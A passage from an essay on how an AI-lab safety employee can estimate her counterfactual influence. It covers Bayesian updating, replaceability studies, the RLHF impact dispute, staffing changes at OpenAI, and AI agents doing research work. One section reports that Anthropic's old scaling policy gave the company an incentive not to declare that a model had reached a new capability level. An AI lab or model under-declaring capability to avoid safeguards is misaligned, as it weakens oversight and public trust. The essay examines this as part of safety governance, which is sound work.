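Suppose that in her note of 20 March she raised her "with" forecast to 45% and her "without" forecast to 30%. If the proposal could only have helped, then out of every 45 cases in which the test came first, it would have come first anyway in 30. The other 15, or a third, depended on her. The fault in the model gave the lab extra time for the test whatever she did, so she lowers that third a little and starts from a 30% chance that the test came first because of her.

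She then sees the minutes of the meeting on 12 April. Before the executives turned to the fault, they refused to wait for the usual ten-day test but agreed to wait for a four-day version, which she had proposed. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the minutes would contain something like this if her claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false, because someone else could have suggested a shorter test. The evidence is therefore six times likelier if her influence was real. Her new probability is:

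(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

The answer depends heavily on the 10%, which is the figure Marr has most reason to set too low. If it should have been 25%, her new probability is 51%, and if it should have been 5%, it is 84%. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, warns that evaluators tend to underestimate how easily the evidence for a favourite theory could arise if the theory were false, partly because they forget or neglect rival explanations. Befani suggests ranges when a single figure would be false precision, so Marr could reasonably report "between 50% and 85%".

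In Befani's example, an organisation wants to know whether its report influenced another institution's strategy. She gives three pieces of evidence and says how likely each would be with and without that influence. The last two columns below are calculated from her figures and a starting probability of 30%.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the influence was real | Chance if it was not | New probability if found | New probability if looked for and absent |
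|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two documents broadly agree | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| They share long identical passages | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |
| The institution saw confidential drafts of the report | 70% | 15% | 67% | 13% |

Broad agreement between the documents is a hoop test, meaning that finding it only slightly strengthens a claim of influence, while failing to find it greatly weakens the claim. People who hope to have had influence tend to look for identical passages and forget to check whether the documents agree at all. Befani therefore advises evaluators to search as hard for evidence that could disprove their theory as for evidence that could confirm it.

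Copied text can also mislead Marr. If the lab's final test plan repeats her four-day schedule word for word, somebody used her proposal, but perhaps only after the executives had, for other reasons, decided to wait. She might put the chance of finding the copied schedule at 60% if the executives would not have waited without her, and at 40% if they would have waited anyway. Finding it would then raise her estimate that they would not have waited without her from 30% to only 39%. Although the copied schedule is good evidence that she contributed, it is weak evidence that the test would have come too late without her.

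Two accounts of the same event count as one piece of evidence. If Marr's manager, who attended the meeting, gives her the same account as the minutes, she can't multiply the odds by six again. Doing so would wrongly raise her estimate from 72% to 94%.

In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier cites later research showing that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. The security team's request may have persuaded the executives that the test should come first, and Marr's shorter version may have made that practical. If the executives needed both, each passes the but-for test, as in the case of the three necessary objectors.

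Marr has an advantage over a historian because she can name the traces she expects before they exist. On 1 March she could have written that if her proposal worked, she expected the minutes to mention a shorter test, and that a decision to wait with no discussion of the test's length would be evidence that it hadn't. If she starts looking only after the decision, she will probably find something in a large company's files that seems to fit.

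### Comparing issues, and periods of absence

A single case can't show what the lab usually does when Marr keeps quiet, so she can compare the decisions she tried to change with those she said nothing about. In the earlier example, the lab changed three of the twelve decisions she tried to change and two of the eight she said nothing about, which is 25% of each.

But she chose when to speak, so the comparison overstates her influence if she picked the easier cases and understates it if she saved her efforts for cases that looked hopeless without her. Her "without" forecasts can help if she writes one for every issue before deciding whether to raise it.

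Suppose these forecasts averaged 10% for the twelve issues she raised and 25% for the eight she left alone. She would then have expected 1.2 changes among the twelve without her involvement, and two among the eight. The lab made two changes among the eight, so her forecasts look about right where she can check them. It made three among the twelve, 1.8 more than she expected without her. She would then have had some influence even though the lab made changes at the same rate in both groups, because she had taken on the harder cases. The extra changes may also be luck, since the lab would still have made three or more about 11% of the time if each of the twelve had an independent 10% chance. And if her forecasts were worse for the issues she cared about most, correcting for difficulty this way would give the wrong answer, and she couldn't tell.

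Leave provides another comparison. If Marr is away for three months and nobody asks whether the tests will come before the release date, that is some evidence that the question gets asked because she is there. If a colleague raises it in her first week away, she is more replaceable as an advocate than she thought.

Leave has selection problems too. Marr will probably avoid going away just before a release, so the lab may have fewer important decisions to make while she is gone. Colleagues may put off a difficult issue until she returns, or take special care because she has asked them to. An unplanned absence, such as an illness, is less affected by these problems, but it still shows only what happens when she leaves for a while. Her software still runs, and the people she has persuaded are still there. If the lab does well for three months without her, that may be because of her work in the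 previous year.

### Choosing by coin

Marr can remove the selection problem for minor matters by choosing at random which ones she raises. She lists twenty small changes that she would like but could do without, such as adding a chart to a weekly report or circulating an agenda a day earlier, and writes a resolution rule for each. She then picks ten at random to ask for and leaves the other ten alone. On average, the two groups will be equally easy to get, so any systematic difference in how many changes are made comes from her asking.

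The difficulty is the size of the sample. Suppose the lab makes 50% of the changes she asks for and would make 20% of them without her, a large effect. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which is its typical random variation, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 10) ≈ 0.20, or 20 percentage points

A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously only when it is at least about twice its standard error, which here means a gap of 40 points. With these true rates, Marr would see a gap that large only about 41% of the time, so she would miss a real effect more often than not. About 11% of the time, the changes she asked for would do no better than the others. To halve the standard error, she would need about forty matters in each group, and few people have eighty small, comparable requests that don't affect one another.

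Even a clear result would be of limited use for judging her influence on major decisions, because an executive gives up far more by delaying a release than a colleague does by adding a chart. The trial could also exaggerate her influence if people listen to her more readily because she now raises only half of her complaints.

She must never flip a coin to decide whether to report a serious hazard. If a model gives dangerous help with a cyberattack, she would have to keep quiet about it half the time. Other people would bear the risk without having agreed to it, and she would learn almost nothing from one case about how often her warnings work. The same applies to security flaws, misleading test results and suspected crimes. She also shouldn't randomise the date of a warning, because a delay may make it useless. She should raise every serious issue she has good reason to raise, and accept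 weaker evidence about her influence.

### Asking the people who decided

For the most important decisions, Marr will therefore depend partly on what other people tell her. An executive who was at the meeting may know things that nobody wrote down. But executives also forget, and they may prefer an account in which they had always intended to be careful.

Marr should ask a colleague how the new order of testing came about, rather than how responsible she was for it. If she asks about responsibility, his answer may reflect how rare her skills are. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked people how responsible different villagers were for building a ship that needed one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. All three had contributed equally, but participants gave less responsibility to those who would have been easier for the village to replace.

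Within a few days of the decision, Marr could first ask an open question such as "What made you wait for the test?" If the executive mentions the four-day version before Marr does, that is better evidence than agreement with a leading question. She can then ask what the executives would have done if the ten-day test had been the only option.

How much an answer counts as evidence depends on who gives it. Befani warns against treating a friendly insider's word as conclusive. Marr's manager, who likes her and wants her to stay, might credit her proposal 90% of the time if it mattered and 60% of the time if it did not. His praise would raise the probability that it mattered from 30% to only 39%. An executive who had opposed the proposal might credit it 50% of the time if it mattered and 5% if it did not. The same answer from the executive would raise the probability from 30% to 81%.

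People are poor judges of their own counterfactuals, so Marr can also ask a colleague who had no part in the decision. He shouldn't know her forecast, because agreement between them is reassuring only if he reached his figure independently. She gives him the dates, the minutes and all the requests for earlier testing, with the names removed, and asks how likely the test was to come first if one of the requests had never arrived. He may guess which request was hers, so she should ask about each in turn, including those from the security team and the government body. If he says 70% and she had written 30%, she should find out what he noticed. He has less reason to overstate her influence, but he can't observe the lab without her either.

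### The dispute over RLHF

A public argument from 2023 shows how much two informed people can disagree about the effect of one line of work, in this case reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second rates highly. The main alternative at the time was to train a model to imitate good answers.

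Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argued that researchers needed to build the simple version before they could study its failures and develop something better. He thought the downside was small, because RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' revenue and because the more important it became, the more certain it was that somebody else would do it.

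OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two months earlier. A critic replied under the post that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities. The critic also argued that RLHF was not inevitable, on the grounds that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which shared many staff with the OpenAI team.

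Christiano answered that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT caught on because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He expected the public to notice anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

Christiano also complained that if people credited every important event in AI with effects this large, the effects would add up to far more than the total. Another commenter replied that but-for impacts can legitimately exceed the total, as when neither of two founders would have started a company without the other. Christiano later softened his objection further because when independent causes push investment up or down, their variances add up, not their sizes. A hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion produce a typical swing of √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, rather than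 $1,000 billion.

Part of the disagreement was about definitions. The critic was counting all investment in AI, estimated at $200–500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that. They then compared estimates of how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16, partly because the extra money seemed likely to go into the most dangerous kind of research, and perhaps to speed it up three to five times as much as other AI spending would.

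These figures concern the release of a product, not the impact of one person. RLHF was one contribution to that product, and Christiano's research was a smaller one. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. That guess and the critic's estimate of 16 weeks could both be right if other people would soon have done Christiano's work in his place.

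The participants also compared models, but neither comparison isolated the effect of RLHF. The critic pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF and which behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained it poorly. A closer comparison was between two OpenAI models, one trained on the most highly rated outputs and the other with RLHF. Several users found the difference modest, but commenters noted that the models' training data might also have differed.

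### Records that would have narrowed the gap

Some of the missing evidence could have been recorded at the time. The critic recalled Christiano once thinking that RLHF was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, but admitted that this might be a false memory and suggested checking old comments. Christiano restated what his position "was and is". A dated forecast from 2019 would have been better evidence than either recollection. It could have given the probability that a product trained with RLHF would reach a stated number of users by the end of 2022, and a separate probability for a similar product trained on examples.

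It would also have been useful to list, during Christiano's research, which other teams were likely to develop the method and when. In 2023, he believed that his colleague John Schulman would otherwise have developed it or something equally good. The critic was unconvinced because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued that the method would speed up commercial products. The critic wanted examples of teams with no close link to Christiano's. Notes kept in 2018 could at least have shown whether any rival projects were under way, although some would have been secret.

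OpenAI could also have kept evidence on whether RLHF made ChatGPT possible. Before the release, it could have asked testers to compare a version trained with RLHF to one trained only on good dialogues, without telling them which was which. If its managers had then written down whether they would release the version without RLHF, the central disagreement would have been much smaller. The company may have done something like this privately, but nobody in the exchange cited it.

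Christiano did recall some wrong forecasts. He had meant to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of a more advanced method around the end of that year, and both timetables were about 2.5 times too optimistic. He had also expected some of the follow-up research to start working with models about a hundred times smaller than it needed. He connected this mistake to the argument against his impact that he found most compelling, that safety researchers could have worked on something else until others developed RLHF. He deserves credit for volunteering these errors, but readers have only his memory as evidence of what he had predicted.

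Better records would not have resolved the whole disagreement. They could not have shown how much an extra billion dollars speeds up AI, or how Google would have behaved if ChatGPT had come out a year later. Christiano also thought he and the critic had a persistent difference in outlook, which a few dated forecasts about one method could not have settled, because he tends to see technology as driven by underlying conditions and the critic sees more chance in it.

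### Impact as time brought forward

Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it had made no difference overall. Christiano replied that doing things sooner or differently matters, and that this is the main effect of work in most of science and engineering. He had made a similar point about the $10 billion, saying it was more reasonable to ask how much investment had happened sooner, and by how long.

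The but-for test therefore needs a date. Without Marr, the lab might still have moved its tests eventually, but not by May. Leaving out the date would then make her impact look like zero. If a new law would have forced the change ten months later, her impact is ten months of earlier testing, or the number of releases in those months.

She will usually be unsure of the later date, but she can average over several possibilities. Suppose the lab permanently adopts the new order, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that it would have done so six months later without her, a 30% chance that it would have taken eighteen months, and a 20% chance that it would not have happened within three years, which is as far ahead as she tries to look. Her expected impact is then:

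0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 18 + 0.2 × 36 = 15.6 months

With a release every four months, that is about four releases. Nearly half of the expected total comes from the 20% chance that the lab would not have changed within three years. That probability is the hardest of the three to judge, and a small change in it changes the total a lot. If she lowers it to 5% and raises the chance of a six-month wait to 65%, the expected total falls to about eleven months.

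The same applies to harm, such as the six-week head start that Marr's software gave a training team. But she can't subtract those six weeks from fifteen months of earlier tests, because a month of faster development and a month of earlier testing don't matter equally. The value of a month can also change over time. Christiano thought that speeding up AI by a week did little harm in 2018, partly because people were then doing so little each week to make it safer. On that reasoning, a six-week head start would do more harm in a year when safety researchers could make good use of the time.

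In her entry of 1 March, Marr recorded only the chance that the test would come first for the next model. She could add the chance that the lab would adopt the new order without her within six months, eighteen months and three years. If she estimates those chances only after the lab has changed the order, she will be tempted to assume that it would never have done so without her.

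## Would someone else have done the same work?

Marr tells her friends that the lab would have hired someone just like her. Her remark combines three predictions: the lab would have filled the post, the work would have been as good, and the field would have reached the same results anyway. Some of these can be true while others are false. A lab may refill a post in a month with someone whose work is never as good as her predecessor's, or a team may permanently lose output that outsiders make up for.

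To estimate whether someone else would have done the same work, economists have studied unexpected deaths. These come closer to removing someone at random than ordinary departures do, since people often leave because their employer is in trouble, or wait until a successor is ready.

### Refilling the post

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) used German social security records to examine about 34,000 worker deaths between 1980 and 2007. It included only full-time workers under 65 who had not been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, which excludes most deaths an employer could have foreseen. It compared each firm with a similar one where nobody had died.

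By the first July after the death, about six months later on average, a firm had 0.34 fewer employees than its match. A year later the gap was 0.12, and after that it was too small to distinguish from zero. If the firms had done nothing, the first gap would have been 0.87 rather than 1, because 13% of the comparable workers had left by then for other reasons. The firms had therefore already closed about 60% of that gap. They did this mainly by hiring (0.40 extra recruits in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third), and existing staff also became slightly more likely to stay.

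After five years, about 43% of the comparable workers had left too. So even if the lab never replaced Marr, she couldn't count a decade of missing work as the effect of her absence, since she would probably have moved on.

The dead worker's colleagues earned about 0.6% more the following year, apparently because the firms were more eager to keep them. From these raises and the hiring figures, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. Surveys of recruitment and training costs usually put the cost at about a month's pay, but they leave out the cost of retaining other staff and the loss of what the worker knew. Jäger and colleagues' range depends on an economic model, so it is less certain than the staffing gaps.

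These firms had 3 to 30 full-time employees, and half of the firms were in manufacturing. The typical worker who died was a 46-year-old man who had served an apprenticeship. An AI lab has more applicants and more recruiters, which should speed up hiring, but it also needs rarer skills. The economists had no suitable data on the firms' revenue or productivity, so they could see that a firm had hired someone new but not how well that person did the job.

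### Restoring the output

What people produce is better recorded in science. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly, and compared each co-author with a similar scientist whose own eminent collaborator was still alive. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down.

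That is a small loss per person, but each star had about 47 co-authors. If all 47 were equally productive, their combined loss would equal the entire output of two to four of them. This is in addition to the papers the star would have written.

To find the reason, the economists checked which co-authors lost most. They were the ones who worked on similar topics to the star or had worked with the most heavily cited stars, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas. If the loss of the star's labor were the whole explanation, close and recent collaborators should have suffered much more than old ones, but they did not. Co-authors of stars with good connections at the main funding agency also did no worse than others.

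MIT News reported that the decline appeared only several years after the death, and that collaborations already under way were unaffected. A handover at a lab could similarly look complete after six months and still leave the team worse off.

These scientists came from roughly the top 5% of their profession, so Marr would be mistaken to apply the 5 to 8% to herself. Most people's absence presumably affects their colleagues less, though nobody has measured the effect this way for ordinary researchers.

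### Whether the field arrives anyway

Co-authors are only a small part of a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers everyone working on the same narrow topics as 452 eminent life scientists who had died, some suddenly and some after an illness. It compares 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

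Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so weighting the two changes by share gives an overall increase of about 5% (0.89 × 8.6 − 0.11 × 20.7), close to the economists' own imprecise estimate of 5.2%. These totals leave out the star's own papers, so they show how others responded but not whether the field recovered everything it had lost.

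The newcomers did different work, drawing on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure while she was alive. Marr could draw two lessons from this. A field can stay just as busy after someone leaves and still drop the question she cared about. A prominent person can also keep others out, and then part of her work replaces work they would have done.

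The economists warn against applying the result to "big science", where costs are so high that a few large teams make up the whole field. Research on the most capable AI models is much like this, because outsiders need a lab's models and computing power to do it.

A scientist was clearly replaceable if someone else was about to publish the same result. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses a database where biologists deposit the structures of proteins and similar molecules, usually months before publication. Teams can't see each other's deposits during that time, so two deposits of the same structure reveal a race. About 5% of the 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017 were in a race.

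Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several such counts and settles on a 2–3% chance that another team beats a typical project to publication. If the first team gave up on a one-year project and the chance stayed at 2–3% every year, he estimates a 54–67% chance that nobody would publish the result in the next twenty years. For a two-year project, that rises to 74–82%. The Cold War is a rough comparison, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation and one side could go decades without discovering what the other had found. A problem had stumped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis for twenty years, and he had asked everyone in America who might help. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

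Clancy's percentages are based on a constant annual chance of discovery, which may be wrong, and they treat all ideas alike. Scientists crowd around problems they expect to matter. In Hill and Stein's data on proteins, the most popular group attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, only 12% of such ideas would still be undiscovered after twenty years. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance nobody can see in advance.

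Li, Lin and Wu (2025) go further in *Is Science Inevitable?* and argue that breakthroughs generally come in multiples. They searched 12,564 influential papers for sets of papers that had displaced the same earlier work. One of their examples is the definition of what a machine can compute, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached separately in 1936. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without being interchangeable, and finding many multiples does not show how many breakthroughs no one else would have made. Li, Lin and Wu still think that funding and collaboration affect how and when a breakthrough arrives, which means an individual could still matter.

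Scientists seem to exaggerate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to lose a race between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27%, but the rate in the data was about 3%. The biologists were worried about losing credit, whereas a lab employee may find it comforting to think that someone else would have done her work, so she has even more reason to check whether it's true.

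### A starting estimate, and what should move it

| Prediction | Closest evidence | Where Marr might start | What should move her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab would refill the post | German firms after a death | 60% within six months, and very likely within two and a half years | How long nearby vacancies stay open |
| The work would be as good | Co-authors of eminent scientists | A small, lasting loss among close colleagues, perhaps visible only after years | Whether colleagues come to her for ideas or for labour |
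| The field would get there anyway | Subfields after a death, and simultaneous discovery | 2–3% a year for a typical idea, and perhaps 10% for one that many people consider important | How many other teams are already trying |

The German figure comes from 34,000 cases, but they are not all like Marr's, so she might give it the weight of only ten cases like hers, six of them refilled within six months. If five people have left neighbouring posts in the past two years and the lab replaced only one of them within six months, her new estimate is (6 + 1)/(10 + 5), or 47%. If the lab had replaced all five that quickly, it would be 73%. The choice of ten is a judgement, but it lets a handful of cases from her own lab change the estimate without determining it.

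For the third prediction, she needs to consider each of her projects separately. Every large lab and several governments want to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack, so somebody would probably have developed a test like hers. A test for a danger that nobody else takes seriously would be much harder to replace, but it might also be worthless, since people sometimes ignore an idea for good reasons.

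### Pay and the chain of candidates

In late December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would be in charge of assessing whether its models could cause severe harm, at $555,000 a year plus shares. An employer with many equally good candidates would not need to offer so much. High pay is some evidence that good candidates are scarce, as 80,000 Hours has argued for the labs in general. 80,000 Hours adds that jobs in safety, governance and security can be very hard to fill, because they require great skill, a detailed understanding of the risks and, in some cases, many years of experience.

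But pay is an ambiguous sign. A lab may pay a lot because a slightly better researcher is worth millions to it, even though the next candidate is nearly as good. Higher salaries also attract more applicants, so a post that was hard to fill at one salary may be easy to fill at a higher one. The time it took to fill the post is more informative, especially if Marr also knows whether the lab raised its offer or lowered its requirements to fill it.

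Taking a job also changes where other people work. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who works in policy, describes a chain in which the runner-up for a job at one charity goes to a second charity, whose own runner-up goes to a third. Each charity ends up with a slightly better employee. The writer was thinking of employers that do good, but if the employers are AI labs and the work is dangerous, the same chain makes several labs slightly better at it.

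The industry gains a worker if the last person displaced fills a post that would have stayed empty, but not if that person leaves AI. Marr can rarely follow the chain of displacements that far, but she may be able to learn where the runner-up went.

In the comments, one reader argued that an employee can also have a large impact by saving colleagues' time. Someone replied that this counts only if the job would otherwise have gone unfilled or the next candidate would not have saved them that time too. That seems right, and it applies to everything else Marr does at work. In her log, she should therefore compare herself with the runner-up, unless the job would probably have gone unfilled.

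### What happened after people left OpenAI

The best-known cases of what a lab does with a job after someone leaves it come from OpenAI. Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that matches humans at most tasks. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the company was splitting up the team. Its economists would report to the chief economist, other members would join other teams, and some projects would go to a new team called Mission Alignment. In February 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment too.

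Nobody refilled Brundage's post, but that doesn't mean the work stopped in 2024. Someone checking after six months would have found most of the people still at OpenAI and some projects taken over by others. By sixteen months, one of the teams that took them on no longer existed.

OpenAI filled the preparedness job in early February 2026, about six weeks after advertising it, with someone from Anthropic, which presumably left a gap there. In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, prepared to leave. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both would replace the head of safety.

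The post has been refilled in the sense that someone is still responsible for safety. But that person is now responsible for research too, and may weigh a delay differently from an executive whose only job is safety. A record that noted only whether there was a successor would leave out this change.

Even basic facts can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Both could be describing the same reorganisation, if some members moved elsewhere and a smaller group kept the name. Marr can avoid this problem in her log by naming the duties in advance, such as signing off the cyberattack test, instead of asking whether "the team" survives.

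We can't estimate a base rate from these cases, because they all come from one company and because reporters write about senior people and closed teams, and seldom about a lab that replaces an engineer in a month. The cases do show that a lab may respond to a departure by reorganising, which the German staffing figures could not show.

### Replacing a whole lab

Even if an AI lab is replaceable, its employees can't infer from this that their own work makes little difference, as some do. Labs and people are replaceable for different reasons. An employee is replaceable because her manager has a budget and can advertise for someone else, whereas a lab is replaceable to the extent that its existing rivals are close behind it.

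In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka estimated the lag for one group of rivals, the developers of models that anyone can download. From benchmark scores, he calculated that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, measured by public release. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

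The labs that trail the leaders by three months can read the leaders' papers, copy products that have proved popular and train on the outputs of stronger models. If the leading labs had never existed, the same capabilities might have arrived years later, so the three-month gap doesn't measure the delay their absence would have caused. If just one leading lab closed today, the delay might be less than three months, since other closed labs are near the front and would hire its staff and rent its computers. The comparison also leaves out models that the labs have not released.

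Marr needs to combine the two kinds of replaceability, because how easily her lab could replace her doesn't determine how much the lab matters. Suppose her software brings the lab's next model forward by two weeks, and nobody else would have written it. If her lab has the most capable models in the world, that level of capability arrives two weeks sooner. If her lab is two months behind the leader, her work doesn't directly bring the leading edge forward, though it may make the leader hurry.

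### When the replacement is a model

Until recently, only another researcher could have done a researcher's work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) on its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% in October, up from 23% in March.

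Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, done under human supervision and rated by the company's own models. OpenAI's 46% covers tasks that people chose to hand to an agent, and people tend to choose tasks they think an agent can do. The OpenAI rate also varied widely, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and someone still has to notice which attempts failed. So neither number is the share of researchers that a lab could do without.

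Automation can raise or lower one person's counterfactual impact. A researcher might complete one experiment a week, spending 20 hours on routine coding and 20 hours on judgement that only she can supply. If an AI agent takes over the coding, she can spend all 40 hours on judgement and complete two experiments a week, so the lab would lose twice as much if she left. But if a colleague with the same agent could supply the judgement just as well, or if the lab is short of computing power rather than people, it may lose very little when she leaves.

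Computing power may well be the main limit on some teams' output. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. When such a researcher leaves, the lab can give that capacity to her colleagues, who can then do part of the work she would have done.

The formula for counterfactual impact in the surgeon example, H − p(R − E), still applies. For routine work, p, the chance that the lab finds a substitute, is now close to 1, and the lab doesn't have to wait to fill a vacancy. E is the value of what the substitute would otherwise have done. For a human candidate, that is the value of another job. For an agent, it is the value of the next most useful task the lab could run with the same computing power, which is about zero if the lab has capacity to spare.

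An agent can take over Marr's software without taking over her attempts to change the release process. A lab could set one up to flag every release date that comes before a test, but someone would have to want that, and an executive may find an automatic warning easier to ignore than a colleague. So her distinction between being replaceable as a programmer and unusual as an advocate has become more important.

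Marr can measure the programming half directly by giving an agent the brief for work she has finished and seeing how far it gets. The agent should start from a copy of the lab's code from the day before she began, because it could find her solution in a later copy. Someone else should write the brief, since she might unintentionally include what she learned from doing the work. She can't run this trial with the runner-up.

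She would need to repeat the estimate of her replaceability. Anthropic's figure went from under 1% to 26% in six months, so an estimate from February could be badly out of date by August. This change also affects how she describes past work. When the training team's lead told her in February that his team would have built her software in six weeks, he may have assumed that engineers would do the work. If agents could have built it in one week by the summer, the team would have had the software by then anyway, and her head start would have ended.

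### A personal replaceability log

Marr can collect most of the evidence about her own post at two moments, when she accepts the offer and when she gives notice. At the start, she records:

- whether the post existed before the lab made her the offer, or whether the lab created it for her;
- how long it had been open, and whether the lab changed the pay or the requirements in that time;
- who the runner-up was, if she can properly find out, or at least how close the decision was and where that person went;
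- how many people at the lab already do similar work.

If the lab created the post for her, the rate at which it refills posts doesn't matter, because without her it would probably have created a different post or none.

When she gives notice, she lists her tasks separately and forecasts who will do each of them. She then checks six and twelve months after leaving, using public information and whatever former colleagues are free to tell her. Suppose she leaves after two and a half years, when the lab has a written rule that dangerous-capability tests come before the release date. The entries might look like this:

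| Task | Forecast on leaving | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the testing software | A colleague with an AI agent takes over within two weeks (90%) | Yes, in three days | Still running, and the training teams use it more than before |
| Judging whether a test result is dangerous | A successor is in post within six months (60%) | No. Her manager does it in spare hours | A successor started in month eight |
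| Objecting when executives want to skip a test | Somebody objects the next time (50%) | Void. Nobody tried to skip one | Executives skipped one, and nobody objected |

In this invented case, the lab replaced the programmer almost at once, the analyst after eight months and the advocate not at all. A single entry of "post refilled in month eight" would have hidden these differences. The third row also depends on the later check, because the need for an advocate didn't arise in the first six months. The output of dead scientists' co-authors fell only after several years, so another check after three years would be sensible if she can still get the information.

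The log measures what the lab loses when Marr leaves, not what it would have lacked if she had never joined. By the time she leaves, she knows the software, the executives and the history of every argument, and no newcomer does. But if she had turned the job down, the runner-up would have spent those two and a half years learning the same things. A difficult departure is therefore weak evidence that her joining made a large difference. The notes about the runner-up are more useful for judging that difference than anything she learns after she leaves.

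## What have insiders changed at AI labs so far?

Marr gave her new testing procedure a 30% chance of being adopted and a 12% chance of being adopted and lasting a year, without looking at any similar cases. Enough is public about four changes at Anthropic and OpenAI to examine them. For each, she can ask what people expected and when they said so, what changed, whether it lasted, what connects it to insiders, and what else could explain it. Executives are insiders too, but a chief executive changing his own company's plans is weak evidence about Marr's chances, because she has to persuade someone first.

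### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its responsible scaling policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, the policy was the first such framework, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, many of them modeled on Anthropic's. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on these frameworks.

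That would be a huge effect for any employee who could show that the policy existed because of her. But Anthropic published it in the company's name, and METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, helped develop and promote the idea in 2023.

Imitation is only one explanation for the other frameworks. OpenAI published its own in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks, so government pressure could explain most of the later ones. OpenAI's looks more like a response to Anthropic, though OpenAI could also have taken the idea from METR.

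The promise to pause lasted 29 months. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a version of the policy without it, arguing that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. Anthropic also said that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached the next level, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Marr's survival forecast would miss this kind of failure, in which a rule stays in force but makes people less candid about whether it applies.

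Anthropic had also weakened the promise before dropping it. In 2023, a footnote allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended the exception to cases where a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards. Someone who only checked each year whether the promise was still there would have missed this change.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that Anthropic had removed "a core safety commitment". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. They were also less worried than others because they had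 "already thought it was unlikely Anthropic would actually pause". They may well have thought so, but they cite no forecast from before the change.

Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. An Anthropic employee who claims credit for the frameworks that other labs copied should also accept some of the blame if they copy this change.

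### OpenAI's promise of computing power

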